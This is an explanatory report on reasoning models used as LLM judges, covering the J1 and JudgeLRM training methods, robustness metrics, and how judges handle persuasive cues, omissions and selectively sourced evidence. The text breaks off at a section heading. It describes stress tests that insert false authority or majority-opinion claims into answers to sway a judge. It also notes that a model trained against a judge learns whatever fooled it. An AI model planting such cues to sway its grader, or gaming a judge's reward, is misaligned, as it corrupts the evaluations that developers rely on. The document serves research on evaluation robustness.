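# Reasoning models as judges of persuasive, incomplete and selectively sourced answers

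## What a reasoning judge is and how its robustness is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. A reasoning judge is an LLM judge that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a score or verdict. Developers use judges because models now write far more than people can check. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that experts needed substantial effort to annotate a few thousand outputs for each dataset in the study, and that a deployed system can produce that many in seconds.

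Researchers do not yet know whether written-out thinking protects a judge's verdict when an answer looks better than it is. They ran many experiments on this between 2024 and 2026, with mixed results. In some, thinking helped. In others it changed nothing, made the verdict worse, or helped with false statements but much less with missing facts. Understanding these experiments takes some vocabulary, a little probability, and attention to what each score measures.

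### What judges are for

In a benchmark, a judge scores or ranks models on questions that have no single right answer for a program to match. In training, the judge's score can serve as the reward, so the model shifts towards answers the judge scores highly. In a product, a judge checks quality by grading each answer or intermediate draft before it goes further. If the judge is fooled, the benchmark's ranking is wrong, or the quality check lets a bad answer through. In training, the mistake compounds because the model learns to produce more of whatever fooled the judge.

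*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, puts the set-up in a formula:

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

Here p is the task, r is the response or responses to grade, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and J is the verdict. The sign ⊕ joins the pieces into one prompt. Because the answer and the instructions share a prompt, a sentence inside the answer can influence the verdict. The judge has only this prompt and what it retains from its training to go on. According to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose judges usually get the user's question and the answer, sometimes with a marking scheme or a reference answer. Judges that check summaries or retrieval-based answers also get the source documents.

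Pairwise judging means choosing the better of two answers, and pointwise judging means scoring one answer alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts for both. With the pointwise prompt, the judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and with the pairwise prompt, it picks the better of two responses. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematics, associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences and pointwise judging with work that needs an absolute mark, such as reward models and feedback to students. The format also affects which mistakes are easy to make. The order of the answers can sway a pairwise judge, a problem that cannot arise with a single answer. But a pairwise judge can compare the answers, so if answer A mentions a side effect and answer B does not, the judge can use A to spot the gap in B, while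 a pointwise judge would have to notice it without that help.

### What reasoning models added

Asking a model to think before it grades predates reasoning models. The pointwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts a line for step-by-step analysis above the line for the score, a format any chat model can follow. OpenAI and DeepSeek went beyond prompting by using reinforcement learning to train o1 (previewed in September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (released in January 2025) to produce long chains of thought, in which the model tries an approach, checks it and often abandons it. The large gains came in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. No program can check a medical summary or a policy argument that way, so the skill would not necessarily carry over to judging one. Both models are now several generations old, so findings about them need a date.

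Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of thinking in different ways. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the reasoning training. They also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with reasoning distilled into it from R1, with the ordinary Llama 3.3. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small Qwen 3 models on the same prompts with thinking mode turned on and off. Comparing the same model in both modes is cleaner, since related models can differ in more than their thinking. Other teams train a judge to think from the start, as with J1.

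Experimenters also vary the effort level they request or the thinking budget, which is the number of reasoning tokens (word fragments) a model may use. The number it does use can differ. A judge with a budget of 8,000 tokens may stop after 900 on an easy pair. If it also stops after 900 with a budget of 2,000, comparing the two budgets on that pair doesn't measure the effect of longer thinking.

### Three ways an answer can mislead

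The most familiar kind is persuasive wording, which covers a confident tone, length, an appeal to authority, or a claim that most people agree. Jayarao and colleagues, for instance, inserted a sentence stating that 90% of people believe one of the two assistants is better, and in another test had a model pad out the worse answer. In these cases the prompt still contains everything the judge would have had without the cue, and the judge's task is to disregard the cue.

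An omission is a needed fact left out of an answer, and a commission is a false or altered statement put in. If a leaflet gives the dose of a drug as 10 milligrams when the dose in the source is 1 milligram, that is a commission. If it leaves out the warning that pregnant women must not take the drug, that is an omission. A judge can find the wrong dose by comparing each sentence in the leaflet with the source, but it cannot find the missing warning this way because no sentence in the leaflet corresponds to it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, give this as the reason judges do so much worse on clinical notes with missing facts. They suggest listing what the source establishes and then looking for each item in the text.

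That remedy needs a source to start from, but a selectively sourced answer leaves out the sources that point the other way, and the judge's prompt does not contain them. Its cited statements may all be true, so checking the citations does not reveal the omission.

A judge can miss an error when its prompt leaves out relevant material, as a case in Kumar and colleagues shows. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three independent runs, since the reply is careful and declines to guess. When the same judge also received the three passages, it flagged the reply because one passage contained a price range per square foot. More reasoning could not have recovered that range from the reply alone. Background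 knowledge can sometimes fill in for a missing source, though Kumar and colleagues found it a partial and unreliable substitute.

A judge facing a selectively sourced answer does have one more thing to work with. It can consider who chose the evidence, and why.

### Naive and sceptical receivers

Economists have studied this situation since 1981 as a disclosure game. A sender holds evidence and wants a receiver to think well of something, such as a product or a company. The sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) adapts a courtroom phrase to describe this sender, who tells nothing but the truth without having to tell the whole of it. A naive receiver takes the evidence at face value, while a sceptical one asks why the sender showed it and what she held back.

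Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller offering a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the law forbids him to lie on the label. If the label promises at least six apples, a sceptical buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and got a better price. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to conceal nothing relevant to the purchase.

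Economists call the mechanism unravelling. Suppose sellers of different quality all keep quiet and buyers treat silence as a sign of average quality. The best silent seller then loses money by staying silent, so he speaks up. This lowers the average quality of those still silent, which gives the next best seller a reason to speak. The process continues until buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst quality. Every step relies on the buyer knowing that a silent seller has something to disclose. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentions the case where the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has, but does not explore it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) summarises Dye's 1985 work on a version of that case, in which a sender may honestly have no evidence. Silence is then ambiguous,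 and senders with bad evidence can hide among those with none.

Most judges are in this weaker position. Gao observes that it is easier to verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete, and the same is true of a list of citations. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The manager then discloses part of the trading record, and investors do not know when trading began. However long the disclosed record is, it may leave out an earlier run of bad returns, so investors have some doubt even about a manager who has disclosed everything.

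People are only partly sceptical about withheld information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) separated concealing evidence from selecting it, in an experiment with 414 students. An urn was chosen, red or yellow with equal odds. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red. In one version she drew a single ball and could show it or not, and in another she drew 50 and could show one.

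Taken at face value, an A ball puts the probability of red at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. That was also the average guess when the sender had drawn only one ball. When she had picked the ball out of 50, the average guess fell to 0.64, so receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. Among 50 balls from the yellow urn, at least one A turns up 99.5% of the time, so if every sender showed her best ball, an A would leave the probability of red almost unchanged at 0.50. A minority of the real senders avoided showing a misleading ball, which made an A somewhat stronger evidence than that. Even so, receivers in this version guessed about ten percentage points too high given how senders actually behaved. The students showed a milder form of selection neglect, which is treating evidence that someone chose to show as if it were a random sample of all the evidence. The experimenters had also told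 them how many balls the sender drew, an advantage that a judge rarely has.

### One favourable study out of three

In a small example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each of three studies is favourable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the others. The author of an answer knows all three studies and cites one favourable one. How strongly should a judge believe the claim?

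Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after a judge sees a citation. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, that probability equals the chance of seeing the citation if the claim is true, divided by the sum of the same quantity and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Both chances depend on how the author chose what to cite.

| How the author chose | Chance of this citation if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief in the claim |
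|---|---|---|---|
| Picked one study at random | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70 |
| Cites a single favourable study if any exists | 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 | 0.973 / 1.630 ≈ 0.60 |
| Cites every favourable study | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189 | 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441 | 0.189 / 0.630 = 0.30 |

A naive judge treats the cited study as a random draw and raises its belief in the claim from 0.50 to 0.70. A judge who knows that the author would cite exactly one favourable study if any existed learns only that at least one of the three studies was favourable, which raises the belief to about 0.60. If the judge instead knows that the author would cite every favourable study, a single citation means that the other two studies were unfavourable. One of them cancels the favourable study and the other lowers the belief to 0.30, so the single citation is evidence against the claim.

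The size of the pool matters as well as the author's habits. With ten studies instead of three, an author who cites one favourable study if any exists will nearly always find one, and the belief falls from 0.60 to 0.51. Farina and colleagues prove a general version of this for senders who show their most favourable evidence. If the number of items shown stays fixed while the pool grows, the receiver's response eventually carries no information about the truth.

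Now suppose the judge doesn't know how many studies the author had, considers one and three equally likely, and knows that the author cites every favourable study. The chance of exactly one citation is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.189 = 0.4445 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.441 = 0.3705 if it is false, so the judge's belief that the claim is true is about 0.55. This is too low for an author whose only study was favourable (0.70) and much too high for one who left out two unfavourable results (0.30). Gao finds the same pattern in a more general model, where the receiver's doubt hurts senders with little data and senders with a lot of data can benefit from leaving some of it out.

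The judge sees the same text in every row of the table. A reasoning judge could spend thousands of tokens correctly confirming that the study exists, that the quotation is accurate and that the result supports the claim, and still arrive at 0.70. Its reasoning helps only if it considers how the author chose the evidence. Farina and colleagues similarly describe their naive receiver as someone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule from a mistaken belief about what the sender does. Suspicion alone does not fix this. A judge that assumes two buried studies will arrive at 0.30 for an honest author who had only one study, an error as large as the naive judge's about an author who buried two.

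### Measuring whether a verdict holds

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. To test persuasive wording, researchers usually run a judge twice, once on the original material and once with an irrelevant cue added. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Wang and colleagues write the two measures as

Accuracy = (number of items where y = y\*) / (number of items)

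Robustness rate = (number of items where y = ŷ) / (number of items)

where y is the original verdict, ŷ the verdict with the cue and y\* the correct one. If a judge keeps 85 of 100 verdicts after the experimenter adds a line about majority opinion, its robustness rate is 85%.

The measure's weakness is that the second formula does not include the correct answer y\*. A judge that picks the worse answer in all 100 pairs, both with and without the cue, has a robustness rate of 100% and an accuracy of zero. The robustness rate also falls when a verdict changes for the better. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, which added a false appeal to authority to the wrong answers, the accuracy of GPT-4o (a model without built-in reasoning) rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while its robustness rate was 0.86. About 14% of verdicts changed and accuracy rose by 14 points, so practically every change was a correction.

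When there are only two possible verdicts, the robustness rate and the accuracy before and after the cue are enough to work out how many verdicts changed in each direction. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% over 100 pairs and the robustness rate is 80%, then 20 verdicts flipped and there are ten fewer correct ones. So 15 went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

The rate also depends on things other than the cue. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge that gives the same verdict on only 90% of pairs when nothing has changed will look less than fully robust to any cue. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports roughly 200% more inconsistency when the candidate answers are closer in quality. Robustness rates from two different sets of answers are therefore hard to compare.

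For pairwise judges, the order of the answers is an irrelevant cue. Position-consistent accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. Suppose a judge gets 65 of 100 pairs right in both orders, 25 right in only one order, and ten wrong in both. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is 77.5%, and its position-consistent accuracy is 65%. A judge that always picks the first answer has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a position-consistent accuracy of zero, while random guessing gives a position-consistent accuracy of 25%. Plain consistency is a looser measure because it also counts pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders, so it is 75% in this example. Jayarao and colleagues report plain consistency for their tests of order, not position-consistent accuracy.

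Omissions require a different design, in which the experimenter copies a sound text and removes a fact from the copy. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed copy below the original, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5, which is also the result for a judge that gives every text the same score. If a judge scores the flawed copy lower in four of ten pairs, ties in five and scores it higher in one, its paired discrimination is (4 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.65.

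A good paired discrimination score is not enough to make a judge usable as a check, because in practice the judge has no intact version of the text to compare with. Suppose three intact texts get marks of 9, 7 and 5, and their flawed copies get 8, 6 and 4. Paired discrimination is a perfect 1.0, because each intact text scores higher than its flawed copy. But judging single texts requires a cut-off, and no cut-off separates these two groups. Flagging everything below 7 catches two of the three flawed texts and wrongly flags one of the three intact ones. Fox and colleagues therefore score their judges on both pairs and single texts.

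For single texts, the measures are the detection rate, which is the share of flawed texts that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound texts that it flags by mistake. Neither is informative alone, because a judge that flags everything detects 100% of flaws. Suppose one judge flags 90% of flawed answers and 88% of sound ones, while a second flags 40% and 5%. Among 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed, the first judge raises 882 flags, of which 90 are right, and the second raises 85, of which 40 are right. The second judge misses more than half of the flaws, but a person can act on its flags, whereas a person using the first judge would still have to review 882 of the 1,000 answers.

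Kumar and colleagues combine the two rates into balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of flawed items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. The trigger-happy judge gets (0.90 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the reticent one gets (0.40 + 0.95) / 2, or about 0.68. If thinking makes a judge quicker to find fault with everything, it can raise the share of flawed items flagged and the share of sound items flagged together. Reporting only the detection rate would make that look like an improvement.

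## J1 and JudgeLRM, judges trained to think before scoring

Most LLM judges are general-purpose models with a grading prompt, but in 2025 several teams used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to judge. They rewarded a model when its verdict matched a known answer and left it to learn what kind of reasoning led to correct verdicts. Two of these judges, J1 from Meta and JudgeLRM from the National University of Singapore, outscored the models they were trained from on standard tests. How well the training protects them from misleading answers depends on the pairs of answers used in it.

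### How Meta made the training pairs

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can compute, and open-ended answers do not come with one. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by using about 22,000 pairs of answers in which one is worse by construction. About 17,000 pairs start from questions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers.

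The WildChat pairs follow a recipe from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). A model answers the user's question, and this becomes the better answer. The model then writes an altered question that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and writes a good answer to it. That reply is used as the worse answer to the original question. For example, if a user asks how to prune an old apple tree, the altered question might be how to plant a young one. The reply can be fluent and correct but still be no use to the user. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also tried asking a model directly for a bad answer. A judge trained on those answers scored 80.7 on RewardBench, a widely used set of about 3,000 answer pairs, while a judge trained on the off-target replies scored 83.8.

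For the mathematics pairs, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a model write several solutions to each problem. They labelled solutions with the right final answer as better than those without it. They then used the whole collection to train EvalPlanner, a judge that writes a plan for the evaluation, carries it out and then gives its verdict. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from ready-made pairs of good and bad reasoning. J1 uses the same data, so comparing the two judges is mostly a way to compare their training methods.

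### The reward, step by step

J1 reads a question and two answers, writes out its thoughts and names the better answer. Whitehouse and colleagues prompt it to set out its criteria, compare the answers in detail and, where useful, write its own reference answer. They also tell it to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. Training gives J1 a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, without grading its thoughts.

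The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used for R1. For each prompt the model writes a group of judgments, five in J1's case, with enough randomness that they differ. The algorithm then compares each judgment's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the five verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right judgment has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update raises the probability of the words in the right judgments and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. GRPO uses the group average as its estimate of the expected reward, while older methods need a second model, a critic, to estimate it. If all five verdicts are right, or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model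 learns nothing from that prompt.

The training update applies to the reasoning as well as the verdict, so reasoning patterns that tend to precede correct verdicts become more common. In J1, these included listing criteria, writing a reference answer and rechecking whether an answer was correct.

Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each answer pair into the same training batch to make the judge less sensitive to answer order. In one version, they added a consistency reward of 1, given only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

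J1 also trains a pointwise version, which gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. The training data shows which answer of a pair is better, but not what score each deserves. So the judge scores the two answers separately and gets a reward of 1 if the better one has the higher score. Scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as scores of 6 and 1. The order of the answers can't affect this version's scores, but it can produce ties.

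### What J1 gained

The larger J1 model started from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 chat model without reasoning training. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same model on 800,000 long chains of thought from R1 to make a reasoning model, so the two allow a useful comparison between reasoning copied from R1 and reasoning trained for judging.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, the base model | 48.6 | 69.5 | 65.7 |
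| The same base with reasoning distilled from R1 | 46.0 | 80.8 | 71.1 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 56.6 | 82.1 | 70.2 |
| J1 70B | 60.0 | 82.7 | 72.9 |
| o1-mini | 64.2 | 80.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 68.9 | 88.6 | 76.5 |

JudgeBench has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and is not swayed by differences in style. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs from tests with checkable answers. The JudgeBench column gives position-consistent accuracy, and the other two columns give accuracy with each pair shown in a single order.

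On JudgeBench, distilling R1's long reasoning into the base model did not by itself improve its score. The distilled model scored 2.6 points lower, but that is only nine of the 350 pairs, too few to safely conclude that distillation did harm. Full R1 did far better, but it is also a much larger model. J1 scored 11.4 points higher than the base model, a gain of about 40 pairs.

On RM-Bench, however, the distilled model gained 11.3 points over the base, nearly as much as J1, so copied reasoning did help on a test that includes style. Saha and colleagues also report RM-Bench scores by difficulty. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 77.5 on the easy pairs to 64.8 on the hard ones, where the answers are detailed and well formatted. EvalPlanner, trained from the same Llama model, scored 81.1 on the easy pairs and 84.3 on the hard ones. This is the best evidence from the trained judges that learning to think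 about an evaluation makes a judge less sensitive to presentation, but it covers formatting and detail, not claims of authority or popularity.

Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 beats R1 on tasks without checkable answers. J1 scored higher on RewardBench overall, 93.3 to 90.6, with its advantage in the safety and difficult chat categories. But they also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, which biases that comparison in J1's favour. On PPE Preference, a set of 10,200 pairs that people had voted on, R1 scored higher, 68.0 to 66.3.

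Every J1 variant thinks before judging, so it is hard to tell how much of J1's gain comes from thinking. A smaller experiment in EvalPlanner gives a partial answer. Saha and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to give only a verdict, which raised its RewardBench score from 84.0 to 86.2. Fine-tuning on examples of correct thoughts and verdicts gave 86.8, so writing out thoughts added little here. The score reached 90.5 only after DPO also trained the model to prefer thoughts that led to right verdicts over thoughts that led to wrong ones.

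During J1's training, the thoughts of most of the 8B pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens and those of the pointwise judge at 300 to 400. The limit was 4,096, so J1 is not a test of very long thinking. Extra computation at test time helped a little. When the 70B judge wrote 32 chains of thought for each pair and took the most common verdict, its overall accuracy on PPE rose from 69.6 to 70.4.

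A conference poster by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) describes a newer version of *J1* that has since replaced these models. It is based on Qwen3-32B, a model that already thinks before it answers, and was trained on pairwise and pointwise judging together. Training raised the base model's score on PPE Correctness from 66.5 to 76.8, but on JudgeBench only from 70.8 to 71.4, a difference of two pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 on JudgeBench. J1's training had earlier added 11 points on that benchmark to a model without built-in reasoning. On hard questions with a right answer, it may therefore mostly teach a chat model to do what a reasoning model already does, though this is only tentative because the models compared differ in size and family.

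### The verdicts that still flip

Whitehouse and colleagues compare the 8B judge with and without the consistency reward. With the reward, the share of verdicts that flipped when the answers changed places fell from 36.8% to 28.7% on PPE Correctness, but only from 27.7% to 26.0% on JudgeBench.

The consistency reward reduced flips, but it did not improve the judge's accuracy to the same degree. On PPE Correctness, it raised position-consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9%. The share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders also rose, from about 24% to 27% (calculated by subtracting position-consistent accuracy and flips from 100%). Accuracy in each order taken separately stayed at 58% to 59%. The judge became more consistent, but some of the pairs it had flipped on were now wrong in both orders. On JudgeBench, the reward also reversed the judge's position bias. Without the reward, the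 judge was right on 63.1% of pairs in the original order and 51.4% in the swapped order. With it, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%.

Training aimed directly at reducing the effect of answer order did not eliminate it. The headline 70B model, trained on both orders but without the consistency reward, still changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped. The Qwen-based judges of 2026 did so on 14.5% to 17.0% of PPE Correctness pairs.

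At 8B, the pointwise J1 scored 57.7 on JudgeBench in position-consistent accuracy, against 45.4 for the best pairwise version, but much of that gap comes from the measure. A pairwise judge has to pick the right answer in both orders, so it would score 25% by guessing at random, while a pointwise judge would score close to 50%. If we average the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and count each pointwise tie as half right, the pairwise judge scores about 58 on JudgeBench and the pointwise judge about 62. On PPE Correctness, the same calculation gives 58.3 for the pairwise judge and 58.5 for the pointwise one.

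### JudgeLRM and the scores of GPT-4

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used GRPO, but with smaller models and a more elaborate reward. They started from Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training data came from JudgeLM, an earlier project with 100,000 examples, each containing a question, two answers and GPT-4's scores for those answers. JudgeLRM writes out its reasoning, then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The training reward is the sum of four parts.

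| Part | What the judge earns |
|---|---|
| Format | +1 for the correct layout, −0.5 if a score is outside the range, −1 for serious errors |
| Ranking | +2 if it ranks the two answers as GPT-4 did, −1.5 if not |
| Distance | +1 for GPT-4's exact scores, +0.6 if the ranking is right and the two scores are off by no more than 2 in total, otherwise 0 |
| Confidence | +0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's, otherwise 0 |

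Suppose GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 5. A judge that gives 9 and 5 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8. One that gives 7 and 5 earns 3.6, because the gap between its scores is narrower. One that scores the second answer higher earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the first answer leaves out an important warning and GPT-4's score doesn't reflect that, a judge that reverses the ranking because of the omission is penalized. J1's pairs avoid this problem because the worse answer is worse by design, regardless of how another model would score it.

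Chen and colleagues tested the judge on 5,000 further JudgeLM examples, again treating GPT-4's scores as correct, and on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. They report F1, which combines the share of a judge's calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On PandaLM, the 7B judge scored 75.05, compared with 59.81 for its base model and 67.98 for the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on the JudgeLM data. On the JudgeLM test, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller, from 83.06 to 84.73.

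The paper also claims that JudgeLRM-7B beat DeepSeek-R1, which had an F1 of 72.48 on PandaLM, but this lead depends on the tied pairs, which make up about a tenth of the test. Without them, JudgeLRM-7B scored 83.47 and R1 83.38. On the full test, R1 agreed with the human labels slightly more often, by 78.67% to 78.28%. Matching R1 is still a striking result for a 7B model, but PandaLM is an undemanding test. In the two items that Chen and colleagues print in full, the answers come from small models released in 2022 and 2023, such as OPT and Pythia, and have obvious faults.

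To find out whether the gains came from reasoning, Chen and colleagues sorted the PandaLM items into five groups by the kind of app they relate to and used a rating prompt to score how much reasoning each judgment required. JudgeLRM did no better than the fine-tuned model in the office group, where 7% of the items needed reasoning, but gained 4.5 points of F1 in the entertainment group, where 29% did. The paper gives a "correlation coefficient of 0.20", but 0.20 is the slope of the line through the five groups, meaning that ten more percentage points of reasoning-heavy items go with about two more points of gain. The correlation is about 0.97, with an R² of 0.95.

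The correlation is high, but it comes from only five points, and the ratings behind it are questionable. One of the two printed items asks for the solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the answers offered are x = 2 and x = 0. The item is rated an easy judgment, 3 out of 10, with the explanation that x = 2 is correct. But x = 2 makes the left side −20. The real solution is x = 4, so both answers are wrong. The pattern is weak evidence that thinking helps more when a judgment takes more working out.

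Rewarding longer reasoning did not help. Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty for hitting the token limit. F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.05 to 71.34, while agreement stayed the same. A judge can evidently learn to write more without judging better, but a threshold of 120 tokens is far too low to show anything about long thinking.

JudgeLRM tests for only one bias, answer order. JudgeLRM-7B gave the same verdict in both orders for 84.5% of pairs, up from 77.1% for its base model and close to GPT-4's 85.8%. Its inconsistent verdicts were more lopsided than the base model's. It favoured whichever answer came second in 10.1% of pairs and whichever came first in 5.4%, compared with 9.9% and 13.0% for the base model. The prompt tells the judge not to be swayed by length and style, but the experiments do not measure whether they affect its verdicts.

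### Other judges of the same kind

DeepSeek trained a similar judge, DeepSeek-GRM, on far more data than J1 used. Whitehouse and colleagues count 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning and 237,000 for reinforcement learning, and report that DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2 on PPE, compared with 69.6 for J1 70B. RM-R1, also from 2025, applies reinforcement learning to reasoning judges but relies on human preference data, while J1 uses synthetic pairs.

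Several newer judges appeared in 2026. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) first give a model some initial skill with a small curated dataset, then improve its thoughts by reinforcement learning, using either a critic model that assembles good and bad examples or a rule-based reward. *JURIST* (2026) describes small judges that choose between candidate programs and are rewarded only for selecting the correct one. *JudgePanel* (August 2026) trains one compact model to imitate a deliberating panel of judges, which avoids running several models. The paper also notes that Meta never released J1's code or models, so other researchers cannot run J1 on new kinds of misleading answers.

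Zhao, Hu and colleagues, in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, study situations closer to those where omissions matter. They built a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic review, and trained a judge to assess reasoning over long source material. They criticize many existing benchmarks for evaluating only the final response and ignoring the context it came from. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, question whether a trained judge keeps working on questions it has not seen and on answers from newer models.

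### What the training pairs leave out

In J1's training pairs, the worse answer is either a reply to an altered question or a solution with a wrong result. Neither method pairs a complete answer with one that is true but selective. A reply to an altered question can still omit something. For example, if the user asks for the benefits and risks of a drug and the altered question mentions only the benefits, the reply will lack the risks. But the judge can find that gap by reading the user's question, without having to consider evidence the question didn't specifically request.

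JudgeLM's 100,000 pairs are less controlled, and some may well set a balanced answer against a one-sided one. But nobody selected them for that contrast, and the reward depends on GPT-4's judgments of them. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness test whether a judge can identify the correct answer, and RM-Bench tests how it handles small changes in content and style. FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built from instructions with several constraints, tests whether it can tell if an answer meets all of them. None of these benchmarks measures how a judge handles selectively sourced answers, so the higher scores of J1 and JudgeLRM don't show whether either is robust to them.

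In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, JudgeLRM-7B checks the facts in an answer but misses what the answer leaves out. The task is to write study notes on the key points of United States history. One answer is vague and repetitive, and the other lists 14 accurate, dated facts. Nine of these are constitutional amendments, and the list stops in 1933. The judge gives the list 9 out of 10 and the vague answer 2, which is the right ranking and the one human annotators chose. In its reasoning, it confirms the list's dates and notices that the vague answer wrongly places the country's founding in 1775. It never mentions that the list omits both world wars and everything since. The omissions are clumsy rather than deliberate, but the judge would have checked the list the same way if someone had chosen the 14 facts to mislead.

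The training may carry over to other kinds of flaw. J1 often writes its own reference answer before it compares, and if that reference mentions a risk that the answer omits, the judge can notice the omission. This works only for facts the model already knows. Training on one kind of pair can also improve performance on another. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on off-target replies to reasoning questions, its score on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 69.2 to 84.2. In the same experiment, however, training on mathematics pairs left the score for difficult chat almost unchanged (58.8, against 58.9 before), and training on safety pairs lowered it to 55.4, so transfer has to be measured for each kind of flaw.

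The reward does not specifically train a judge to consider how the author chose the evidence. On J1's pairs, a judge can earn the full reward every time by checking whether the reply fits the question and whether its statements are correct. GRPO reinforces a habit only if it tends to accompany better verdicts than the rest of the group's, and checking for missing sources would seldom do so on these pairs. It could even lower the reward if it led the judge to reject a sound answer.

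Adding the missing kind of pair would be straightforward. A developer could take an answer that cites studies on both sides, delete the unfavourable ones, adjust the conclusion and label the result as worse. J1's method needs only that label. But a pairwise judge would see the deleted studies in the other answer, and could earn its reward by preferring whichever answer cites more. The pointwise version would have to give the one-sided answer a lower score without seeing the full one. Even then, the developer would need pairs in which the shorter answer is the honest one, or the judge might learn to reward length.

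## The same model with thinking switched off, on and up

Hybrid models allow a cleaner test of thinking than J1 does. Their thinking can be switched on or off, and often adjusted in amount, so a researcher can run the same weights on the same answers and change little besides the thinking. Two studies of judges used the switch, and a third used the effort setting. Three other studies looked at models making decisions or answering questions rather than grading, but they reveal mistakes that anyone measuring a judge's thinking could also make.

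### Small judges, padded answers and other cues

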